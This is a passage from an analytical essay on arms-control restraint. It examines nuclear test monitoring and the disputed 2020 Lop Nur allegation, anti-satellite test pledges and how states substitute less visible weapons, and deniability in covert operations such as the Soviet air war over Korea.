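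The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs the treaty's monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities in operation. The network uses seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026) puts its detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

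Seismologists convert the magnitude of a signal into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions. One widely used version, for hard rock like that at the old Soviet site in Kazakhstan, is

M = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. An explosion of 500 tonnes gives a magnitude of about 4.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.3 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5.

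The constants also depend on the local rock, and this has caused false accusations. In the 1970s and 1980s American officials suspected Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, partly because they estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula fitted to Nevada. The ground beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic energy, so a bomb there must be bigger to produce the same magnitude. A Soviet test within the limit could therefore look like a violation.

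The 500-tonne threshold varies from place to place, especially on the continents (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). At a site of past explosions, analysts can lower it by searching new recordings for the pattern those explosions left. Two experts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), think this method could reveal a new explosion of a few tons or less at a known test site.

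Detecting an event is easier than identifying it. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, so a network that tried to identify everything above 2.75 instead of 4.2 would have nearly thirty times as many to rule out. It would miss fewer violations but risk more false alarms. Even with the present threshold, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, has had to reject social-media claims, reported by Rudaw, that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

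A state can also weaken the signal by *decoupling*, which means exploding the device inside a large underground chamber instead of in close contact with the rock. The pressure spreads over the chamber walls, and less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, the largest recorded reduction made an explosion in a salt dome look 70 times smaller than it was. The study's estimate for hard rock was a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov writes that the network's threshold is too high to detect a weapon-sized explosion hidden in this way.

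### The signal of 22 June 2020

The American government had voiced concern since 2019 about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang, but made no direct accusation until 6 February 2026. That day Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the UN Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such activities. The text of his speech, DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, also refers to preparations for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but gives no yield for the 2020 event.

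On 17 February, his colleague Christopher Yeaw cited as evidence a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. The formula above gives a yield of about five tonnes of TNT if the source was an explosion in full contact with hard rock. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. It found strong compressional waves like those from an explosion, but noted that a natural earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

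The CTBTO's statements were no more conclusive. On 6 February the organisation said that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February, a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said that the data could not establish their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change unexplained and asks whether American officials had contacted the organisation in between. The statements may differ simply because the first addressed reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, while the second addressed a specific minute.

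China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a Polish analysis published on 17 February, noted that no other government had confirmed the charge. The dispute is over whether anything happened at Lop Nur. Deniability is not at issue, since nobody doubts who controls the site.

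Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched geological databases and found no seismic event at the site on the day of the alleged test. Neither result is strong evidence against the allegation. A decoupled test deep in a tunnel may not disturb the surface, the images covered only part of a large site, and the databases evidently did not include the small events that the CTBTO later described. Rodgers and Bermudez call the imagery inconclusive.

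SWP is readier to believe the charge. It starts from a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes for a coupled explosion and multiplies by a decoupling factor of at least 20 to 40, which gives a true yield of at least 200 to 400 tonnes. It adds that nobody has independently verified the 10-tonne figure and that the evidence remains inconclusive. The range is wider still if the starting figure varies as NORSAR's does, or if the chamber was in salt:

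| Yield if coupled (tonnes) | Factor of 20 (rock, low) | Factor of 40 (rock, high) | Factor of 70 (salt, record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| 10 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| 15 | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |

The sources disagree about which factor applies at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and so suited to decoupling, whereas Liang reports that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. The difference matters because a state could learn more from a larger test. According to the National Academies study, explosions under 100 tonnes are useful for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton would let a state work on better and more compact weapon designs.

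SWP argues that 200 to 400 tonnes is too much for a permitted experiment with conventional explosives, so the event was probably nuclear. This argument is partly circular, because the larger figure assumes decoupling, and a state is unlikely to build a chamber to muffle a legal experiment. Without that assumption, the evidence is a signal equivalent to about 10 tonnes, which could have come from a small earthquake.

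SWP also argues that the second tremor was the chamber collapsing after the explosion. The CTBTO's published coordinates put the two events roughly 60 kilometres apart and both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If those positions are approximately right, the second event cannot have been the collapse of a chamber made for the first. But NORSAR thought the location could not be determined precisely, so the coordinates do not rule out a Chinese test either.

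A member state could request an on-site inspection in a case like this only once the treaty is in force. If the organisation's executive council approved, an international team would search the area. About 250 experts rehearsed the procedure in Namibia between 10 October and 20 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Washington might also publish more of what it knows. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the US has intelligence beyond the seismic readings (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

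### What the suspicion has done to restraint

The American threat to resume testing came before the detailed accusation. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, citing Russian and Chinese tests. His energy secretary soon played this down. Russia's defence minister nevertheless responded by proposing to prepare for tests at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, and said these could take place at short notice. In a speech in February, DiNanno explained that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield in breach of their moratoria, and quoted Iklé's 1961 article on what follows detection.

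The consequences so far have been modest. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives and tracer materials in a tunnel at the Nevada site. NNSA (2026) describes the experiment as a way to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the kind it says China carried out in 2020. Sensors recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gases. Such an experiment does not breach the moratorium and may raise the chance of detecting the next hidden test.

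A week later CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had spent months discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. China had first raised the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, adds that the officials had considered test sites as well as laboratories, but that the contacts were informal and that Reuters could not verify the story. China and Russia had earlier declined a Biden administration invitation to observe the Nevada site.

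Visits would do more to reassure each side about the present than to settle what happened in 2020, because the radioactive gases that would reveal a test decay within months. All three countries have been digging and building at their test sites. Satellites show this work but not its purpose, since the same tunnels can serve permitted experiments or a future explosion. Washington, which could not see the test preparations in 1961, can now see activity that may or may not be preparation for a test.

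Preparation time still matters, because a rival that had secretly prepared could again finish a useful test series before the United States had properly begun. According to the official American schedule that SWP cites, the United States would need six to ten months for a basic test with few instruments, two to three years for a fully instrumented one, and up to five years for tests to develop a new weapon.

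No state is known to have resumed open explosive testing. Kimball said on 9 October 2026 that nobody was openly violating the treaty. On 17 November Floyd still described resumption as a danger to avoid, warning in Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026) that one test could set off a domino effect.

### Whether small tests can unravel the whole

One interpretation is that restraint is firm above the detection threshold and doubtful below it. The five older nuclear powers have conducted no known large test since 1996. For several years, American compliance reports have accused Russia of failing to keep its moratorium, but neither country has resumed open testing as a result. This is what the model predicts when monitoring is good for big violations and poor for small ones.

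It also helps that the United States has little to gain from answering a suspected test with its own. SWP and the CSIS analysts agree that the United States, with its long record of tests and its advanced simulations, would lose from a general resumption, while China would learn a great deal. That makes an American return to testing unlikely on technical grounds, but it also makes the threat of one a weak deterrent, because resumption would hurt the United States more than the suspected cheat.

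Others fear that suspected small tests could end the restraint altogether. Experts who spoke to Michigan Public (2026) saw the February accusations as a further unravelling of the norm. A government that believes its rivals are cheating has less reason to keep its own promise, and the clause in the American law gives the United States a legal way out. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, similarly warned the General Assembly in August that any resumption of testing would risk reciprocal tests and an arms race, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

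The order of events suggests that suspicion has served more as a justification than as a cause. Officials in Trump's first administration had already considered a test to push China into arms talks. The conservative Heritage Foundation called for immediate testing before the 2024 election. The State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention explosive tests by China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026), and Trump made his announcement six months later. Classified evidence may have arrived in between. On the public record, though, some people in Washington wanted to test before they could cite the June 2020 signal.

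The first interpretation therefore fits conduct up to November 2026 better. Suspected small tests have not been enough to end restraint, and they probably would not end it unless a government wanted to test for other reasons. They have made a decision to test easier to defend, and better detection of large explosions would not change that.

An outcome between the two is also possible. If the United States took "equal basis" literally and carried out very small nuclear tests, restraint on large explosions might survive while the rule against all explosions did not. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest, as a fallback if the administration insists on testing, an agreement to permit and monitor tests below perhaps 500 tonnes. Schelling's doubts about selective moratoria count against this proposal. Decoupling would also make the limit hard to verify, because a distant seismometer cannot distinguish a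 permitted explosion in contact with the rock from a much larger one in a chamber. The parties would therefore need instruments at the test sites, and they have not yet granted each other that access under the simpler rule.

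## Anti-satellite tests: a visible act with less visible substitutes

Destroying a satellite is even harder to hide than exploding a nuclear weapon. Seismologists can disagree about a faint tremor, but a missile that hits a satellite leaves hundreds or thousands of fragments in orbit, which governments and private companies can track for years. Four countries have carried out such tests: the United States, Russia (and the Soviet Union before it), China and India. Since 2022, the United States and several dozen other countries have promised not to. None has openly broken that promise, but work has continued on anti-satellite technologies that leave no debris or have a plausible peaceful use.

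### Which weapons leave a trace

A *direct-ascent* weapon is a rocket, launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft, that puts a guided projectile in a satellite's path. The collision is fast enough to shatter both objects, so the projectile needs no explosive. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet from a private foundation that studies space security, notes that these weapons closely resemble the interceptors built to hit ballistic missiles in mid-flight.

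A state with good missile defences already has most of an anti-satellite weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, an analysis from August 2026, gives the rule of thumb that a missile can lift a payload about half as high as its maximum range. On a flat Earth without air resistance, a missile launched at speed v can travel up to v²/g along the ground or v²/2g straight up, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can thus reach a satellite about 1,000 kilometres up. Satellites are also easier to hit than warheads because they follow predictable paths and release no decoys.

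A *co-orbital* weapon is itself a satellite, or something that a satellite releases. It may ram its target, grab it or fire at it. Most of the skills involved have peaceful uses, such as refuelling and repair. In 2022 a Chinese satellite, SJ-21, moved a dead navigation satellite into a disposal orbit. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) lists SJ-21 among "inspection and repair" systems that could also serve as weapons. An American company had demonstrated in 2020 that it could move another spacecraft. Even a collision may be accidental. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft bumped into a US Navy communications satellite while practising an approach to it, as Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) recounts.

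Other attacks don't require hitting the satellite. Jammers drown out its signals, lasers dazzle or damage its sensors, and hackers attack its software or ground stations. These attacks usually leave no debris, and the victim may struggle to work out who was responsible.

A destructive direct-ascent test is plainly visible because it creates debris that other countries can track. By the end of January 2007, the American public catalogue listed 40 pieces from China's test that month, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007). The total later passed 3,500, counting only pieces larger than about 10 centimetres. When Russia destroyed one of its satellites in November 2021, US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces the same day.

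A rocket and projectile that can destroy a satellite leave almost no debris in orbit if they hit a ballistic missile instead. Neither the projectile nor the missile is moving fast enough to stay in orbit, so the fragments fall back to Earth. A state can therefore use missile intercepts to practise most of what it needs to destroy a satellite.

### The Soviet pledge and the American test

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised that his country would not be the first to put any type of anti-satellite weapon into space. A United Nations document records this as a unilateral moratorium on such launches, to last as long as other countries did the same. Andropov also offered to negotiate the elimination of existing anti-satellite systems.

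Western military experts quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov’s space vow cautiously welcomed* thought Andropov had timed the pledge to coincide with an American test expected within weeks. Podvig (2013), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, describes the Soviet push for limits on space weapons as part of Moscow's response to American missile-defence plans. The offer would also have preserved a Soviet lead, because the Soviet Union had been testing orbital interceptors since 1968 and the new American weapon had not yet destroyed a target.

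The Federation of American Scientists nonetheless urged Washington to accept a moratorium on tests. It argued that there was still time to stop because neither side could yet seriously threaten the other's satellites. It also warned that limits on the American weapon, a small rocket carried by an F-15 fighter, might be impossible to verify. A test ban was attractive partly because it might still limit this weapon. Other countries could see a test, but they would have had great trouble counting the rockets.

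The Reagan administration went ahead, arguing that the United States needed a weapon to match the Soviet one. In 1985 an F-15 launched a missile that destroyed an old American satellite, leaving almost 300 trackable pieces. Congress then imposed the restraint that Reagan had refused, barring further tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow held off, according to the Lowy Institute's article *Golden Dome* (October 2026). The following year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

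The restraint therefore survived an open defection. The Soviet Union did not resume destructive tests after 1985, although the United States had not met Andropov's condition. Congress's condition closely matched his. The two governments signed no agreement, but each side's formal position made its own restraint depend on the other's.

Even then, the rule had an exception in Delta 180, a 1986 American experiment in which one spacecraft intercepted another in orbit. The experiment was missile-defence research and used neither the F-15 nor its missile, but it gave American engineers experience of hitting an object in orbit.

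### Was the long lull restraint?

After 1985 no country destroyed a satellite with a missile until 2007. The evidence that this was restraint is fairly good for the first few years, because both superpowers had weapons they could test and Congress's ban depended explicitly on what the Soviet Union did.

The case weakens after the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991. The United States no longer faced a rival whose satellites posed much of a threat, and it has not stated an intention to field a dedicated direct-ascent weapon since the Cold War (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Russia had little money for new weapons. China did not begin flight-testing its own system until 2005, so it was not meaningfully holding back before then.

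The lull in testing was thus probably due to a tacit bargain for a few years and to a lack of need or means for most of the rest. China, whose 2007 test ended the lull, had never been party to the Soviet–American arrangement and so was not defecting from it. France was likewise an outsider when it tested a nuclear bomb during the moratorium of 1958–61.

### Four tests in fifteen years

| Year | Country | Official explanation | Trackable debris |
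|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | The test threatened no other country | Over 3,500 pieces |
| 2008 | United States | To stop a failing satellite's toxic fuel reaching the ground | About 175 pieces |
| 2019 | India | To show that India could defend its satellites | Hundreds of pieces |
| 2021 | Russia | The debris endangered nobody | Over 1,500 pieces |

China's test did by far the most lasting damage. Its missile hit an ageing weather satellite at 865 kilometres, where the air is too thin to bring debris down quickly. More than 2,500 pieces were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy* (2025). The American government had detected two earlier launches of the same system, in 2005 and 2006. The *New York Times* reported in April 2007 that Washington had known about the test and kept silent. Beijing took 12 days to confirm the test.

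A year later the US Navy destroyed an American reconnaissance satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. The satellite was low and already falling, so most of the debris soon burned up. Whether or not the satellite's fuel was the real reason for destroying it, the operation showed that the United States could turn a missile-defence interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon at short notice.

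India also chose a low target and said that the debris would fall within weeks. Some of it stayed up much longer, and one trackable piece was still in orbit in April 2022, three years after the test. Russia's target was higher. The seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules, and the station had to move to avoid debris from the test the following June.

Outsiders detected all four tests and knew who was responsible, so poor observability cannot explain why testing returned. The weakness was in the response, since none of the four countries faced serious consequences. The American statements that followed were also selective. The 2022 pledge referred to Chinese and Russian tests but not to India's or America's own. In the repeated game, this corresponds to a low chance of serious punishment even though detection and attribution were close to certain.

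A successful test also proves that a country can destroy a satellite, and later punishment cannot take that knowledge away. The country then has much less to gain from a second test. China, India and Russia have each destroyed one satellite with a missile and have not done so again. Their present restraint is therefore as hard to interpret as the lull of the 1990s.

### The pledge of April 2022

On 18 April 2022 the United States committed "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent [anti-satellite] missile testing". *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the United States also sought to make this an international norm. The State Department pointed out that many parties could verify the commitment and attribute any breach.

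The promise covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. A state that makes it may still fly a projectile past a satellite, aim at an empty point in space that stands in for one, or hit a ballistic missile. The promise does not apply to co-orbital weapons, lasers or jammers. It also allows a state to develop and deploy direct-ascent missiles, and even to use them in a war.

Canada joined the American pledge in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had followed by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States. None of those 37 had ever conducted such a test, so only the American pledge clearly rules out something the country making it had done before.

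In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. SpaceNews (2023) reports that 155 states voted in favour, nine voted against, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India. These three were the only other countries that had destroyed satellites.

Russia and China say the rule is too narrow. They want a treaty that bans placing weapons in orbit and using force against objects in space. The United States has long rejected their draft, arguing that it would not deal adequately with ground-based missiles and could not be verified (Wilkins, 2026, *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space*). American diplomats now propose rules about behaviour instead of bans on types of object. A missile test that fills an orbit with debris is easier to define than a space weapon, since a satellite that can repair another can also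 disable it.

Each position also serves the interests of the government that holds it. The pledge forbids a kind of test that Russia and China have each carried out, and the United States loses little by forgoing such tests. The treaty would block the orbital interceptors that the United States wants for missile defence, while leaving Russian and Chinese ground-based missiles largely unrestricted. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values.

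By October 2026 the United States had not withdrawn the pledge, but Congress had never written it into law, so any administration could drop it. In July the American delegation to a UN working group on space listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour, and none mentioned the pledge.

### How a visible rule leads to substitution

When rivals choose a rule because it is easy to check, they tend to encourage substitution. The military purpose behind the forbidden act remains, so states pursue it by other means. Those means tend to be harder to see or classify, because the rule already covers the obvious one.

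The model of detection makes the incentive clearer. Suppose a destructive test is worth G to a state and a substitute is worth S. The rival catches and answers a destructive test with probability q₁ and the substitute with probability q₂, and an answer costs the state L. The substitute is the better choice if

G − S < (q₁ − q₂)L.

If L is 18, as in the earlier example, and q₁ is 1 while q₂ is 0.2, the right-hand side is 14.4, so the state would choose even a much worse substitute. The value of q₂ can be small even when the rival sees the substitute clearly, because the rival may have no agreed ground for objecting to it.

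China's record since 2007 fits this pattern. The fact sheet on its programme lists over a dozen tests since 2005, but only the 2007 test created long-lived debris. In January 2010 China hit a ballistic missile in what it called a missile interception test. Outside analysts believe China used the system that had destroyed the weather satellite in 2007. In 2014 the United States accused China of a non-destructive anti-satellite test, and China replied that it had again been intercepting a missile.

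Both descriptions of such a test can be true, because the same hardware does both jobs. For several later tests, no public evidence shows an anti-satellite purpose. But by 2021 American intelligence judged that China, which had carried out only one destructive test, had fielded missiles meant to destroy satellites in low orbit.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that states do not need destructive tests because missile-defence trials and simulations are good enough. If so, a ban is easy to accept but does little to limit the weapons themselves. Military planners might still distrust a weapon that has never destroyed a satellite. In that case, a ban would constrain newcomers more than the four countries that have already tested.

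The evidence suggests that the pledge leaves weapons activities in orbit free to grow and does little to make them easier to observe, but the pledge is not to blame for the competition now under way there. According to the Space Force, Russia launched probable prototypes of orbital weapons in 2017 and 2019, before the pledge existed, and again in 2022, 2024 and 2025. Neither Russia nor China accepted the rule, so neither needed a way around it. American interest in orbital interceptors comes mainly from missile defence, and the Reagan administration explored the same idea in the 1980s.

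### Weapons in orbit in 2026

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, announced that the United States had "space control weapons" in orbit. No American official had said so before. *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) lists what the government withheld, including what the weapons do, how many there are and whether anyone has tested them. China called on the United States to halt its military build-up in space (Baptista, 2026, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*), and Russia also objected.

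Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* suggests that these weapons are probably jammers or devices that send false signals, since American policy is to avoid making debris. If that is right, the United States has chosen a substitute that respects both its pledge and the reason for it. But this guess is based on the policy, so it is not evidence that the policy shaped the weapons. No treaty prohibits conventional weapons in orbit, although the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear ones.

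A Chinese test the following month was much less visible than the one in 2007. In late October a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three unnamed people cited by Reuters (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). They did not say whether the projectile hit. Chinese state media had described the satellite's mission as research on the space environment. The Pentagon said it knew of the test but gave no details.

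The public learned of the event in December. Private trackers had missed it and went back to their records, as Novelly (2026) describes in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*. The tracker LeoLabs found "minor indications" of odd behaviour on 2 September and 27 October, but not enough to establish a link. Other observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan on 31 October, but the connection is unconfirmed, as Trevithick (2026) writes in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*.

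Intelligence agencies in the United States, China's main rival, evidently saw more of the test than the private companies did, but it was much harder for everyone else to check. A rule that depends on international disapproval needs other governments to know what happened, and in this case they have had to rely largely on anonymous American sources.

The weapon is just as hard to classify. Two of the Reuters sources said that American officials also regard it as a threat to satellites, because an interceptor that can hit a missile could hit a spacecraft. The 2022 pledge would not forbid such a test even if China had joined, because the projectile came from orbit and its target was not a satellite.

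The United States is pursuing the same technology through Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system that may include hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of the system and hopes to hold a first test in 2028. The interceptors could also attack satellites (Secure World Foundation, 2025). The United States can build them without breaking its promise, but doing so will make it harder to persuade Russia and China that the promise is a serious concession, since the two countries named Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025 as the kind of threat their treaty would stop.

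### What a narrow rule can still prevent

A rule that fails to stop competition may still prevent its worst side effect, orbital debris. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from tests by the four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. China's 2007 test produced about half of the total and roughly nine-tenths of what remains. Preventing another such test would therefore be valuable even if every other kind of anti-satellite work continued.

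Debris also gives states a reason of their own to hold back, because it threatens the country that made it along with everyone else. In the repeated game, this amounts to subtracting a cost D from the payoff to defection. The required chance of detection and response becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − D − R) / (δ(R − P)).

With the earlier values (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9), the requirement falls from 0.11 to 0.06 if D is 1. If D is 2, it falls to zero, and a state would refrain from testing even if nobody were watching. Jamming makes no debris, so D does nothing to discourage it.

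D is larger for countries that depend more on satellites, which helps to explain why the United States moved first. China's stake is growing. It had more than 1,500 payloads in orbit by mid-2026 and is building two very large communications networks. It recently had to launch an emergency spacecraft to its space station after debris damaged the window of another spacecraft. Shared harm restrains a state less if it expects its enemies to suffer most of it, which makes Russia a harder case. Russia's space programme is shrinking, and American officials say that it is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten satellites of every nationality.

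Destructive attacks may also be losing some of their military value. Many new networks consist of hundreds or thousands of small satellites, so destroying one achieves little. In current wars, countries have used only non-destructive weapons against satellite services, mostly jamming and cyberattacks. This shift is an improvement if the alternative is debris that stays in orbit for decades. But governments may misread what they see. In May 2026, for example, Russia moved four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses for intelligence. A government watching such a move has to guess whether it is surveillance, a threat or the start of an attack.

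Tying the rule to the harm instead of the weapon could improve it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that states consider a ban on all tests that create debris, including those by co-orbital systems. Such a ban would still be easy to monitor and would close the gap that allows one satellite to destroy another in a test. It would not cover jammers, close approaches or most trials against ballistic missiles. Russia and China would probably still object that it leaves American interceptors in orbit.

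## Deniability: covert operations that both sides know about

When someone jams a satellite, its owner can often work out who did it but may prefer not to say so. Governments have long treated covert operations the same way. For instance, American and Soviet pilots fought each other over North Korea for more than two years while both governments concealed it. Such silence can make a restraint easier to break, but it can also keep the breach from leading to a larger war.

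### Plausible and implausible deniability

The US National Security Council gave the classic account of plausible deniability in 1948. It wanted covert operations to hide American responsibility from outsiders, so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". A denial is plausible if someone who knows about the act could reasonably believe the government was not responsible, and implausible if informed people already know that it was.

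Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many well-known covert operations were implausibly deniable from the start. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In the 1980s President Reagan hinted openly that the United States was helping the Afghan resistance. A government's role can therefore be apparent even if the government doesn't acknowledge it. By 1964 British officials distinguished untraceable operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's part, from merely deniable ones, which ministers thought they could disclaim in Parliament or at the United Nations despite the evidence.

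A denial reaches several audiences, which seldom know the same things. The rival government usually knows the most. In the 1960s, for example, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret operation against his interests in Yemen. The rival's public may know much less, so its leaders face less pressure to retaliate. Among allies, a little doubt may be enough to delay a joint response. Cormac and Aldrich think unacknowledged operations let Russia exploit slow decision-making in NATO, citing cyberattacks on Estonia and Latvia. A government may even want its own voters to hear the rumours. Unnamed American officials told reporters about CIA drone strikes in Yemen in a way that built support for a programme they would not officially confirm.

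### Two opposed claims

The argument that deniability erodes restraint follows from the model of detection, in which a denial lowers the expected penalty for defecting even if the rival is certain to detect it. Deniability can also make new kinds of defection attractive. In January 2024 the US Justice Department charged three people over a murder-for-hire plot against an Iranian dissident, which it traced to Iran's intelligence ministry. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the 'New Threat' Environment* treats such operations as a persistent feature of peacetime that upsets the norms of conduct between states.

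In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets because both want to stop a limited war from growing. Shulsky's (2019) review of the book, also titled *Secret Wars*, describes two ways secrecy helps. It keeps angry publics from demanding victory whatever it takes, which leaves leaders free to settle for less. The rival can also infer that the intervening state wants to keep the conflict limited, since a government that wanted a wider war would have little reason to hide its involvement.

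Carson borrows a theatre metaphor from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The rivals are actors who can see each other backstage, while the public sees only the limited war on stage (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*). Carson calls their cooperation collusion, but it is mostly tacit. His theory correctly predicts the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of the 16 interventions he examines, according to a review in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020).

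Both claims can be true, depending on what a government would do if it could not deny its actions. Suppose restraint is worth R to a government, a deniable violation is worth C and an open violation is worth O, after allowing for the likely response to each. If C > R > O, the government would hold back if it had to act openly, so deniability has caused the restraint to break down. If C > O > R, the government would break the restraint anyway, so deniability has only replaced an open violation with a covert one.

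### Korea: a secret air war with limits

Stalin's behaviour in October 1950 suggests that he would not have fought openly. He had promised Mao Zedong that the Soviet Union would handle the air war in Korea, but by 10 October he had gone back on this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. Instead, he offered more aircraft and limited air support, and Soviet pilots began combat patrols in November.

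Soviet pilots in the Korean War flew from Chinese bases in jets with North Korean markings, and wore North Korean uniforms. They had orders to speak Korean on the radio, but few of them understood it, so they carried lists of common phrases spelled out in Russian letters. This did not work in combat. By the end of March 1951, American intelligence had intercepted radio transmissions of pilots and ground controllers speaking excellent Russian.

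The fighting was large-scale. John Schuessler, a political scientist who contributed to Goddard's roundtable, cites an estimate that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews, took part over the course of the war. A Soviet account in the Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953) gives the corps's losses as 110 pilots and 319 aircraft. It also claims that the corps shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with the 139 losses in air combat that the US Air Force acknowledged.

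The Soviet pilots nevertheless kept to strict limits. They had orders to stay over territory held by Communist forces and to avoid the Yellow Sea, where the enemy might pick up a pilot who bailed out. In May 1951 one pilot who came down in UN-held territory shot himself rather than be captured. The corps's assigned area at first ended at the Yalu River and the coast and later extended up to 75 kilometres into North Korea.

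American analysts understood these limits. The State Department's July 1952 intelligence estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, found that "a de facto air war exists over North Korea" between UN forces and the Soviet Union. It judged that Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more aircraft on the same terms without serious risk of a wider war, but was unlikely to believe it could send Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. The superpowers were no longer avoiding direct combat, but they still limited where they fought.

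Washington helped by keeping quiet. Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the American public would have demanded retaliation if it had known, and that the government did not want war with the Soviet Union. This is good evidence for Carson's account of domestic pressure, though it is a recollection. American officials also had an intelligence reason to stay silent, because an announcement could have prompted the Soviet pilots to change how they used their radios.

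Secrecy was not the only thing that kept the Korean War limited. China sent a huge army, thinly disguised as "volunteers", and the United States still did not extend the war to Chinese territory on a large scale. Stalin's fear of American bombers might have kept his pilots away from the front even if both governments had admitted that the pilots were in the war. But the need for secrecy probably influenced the exact limits on Soviet flights, since the orders kept pilots away from places where UN forces could capture them.

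### Laos: neutrality in name

In Laos, denial protected a diplomatic settlement that neither side was keeping. On 23 July 1962, fourteen governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, signed a declaration in Geneva promising to respect the country's neutrality and keep foreign troops out. Enforcement relied partly on an unwritten understanding between the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgi Pushkin. Under it, the Soviet Union would ensure that the Communist side complied, and North Vietnam would stop using Laos as a route into South Vietnam.

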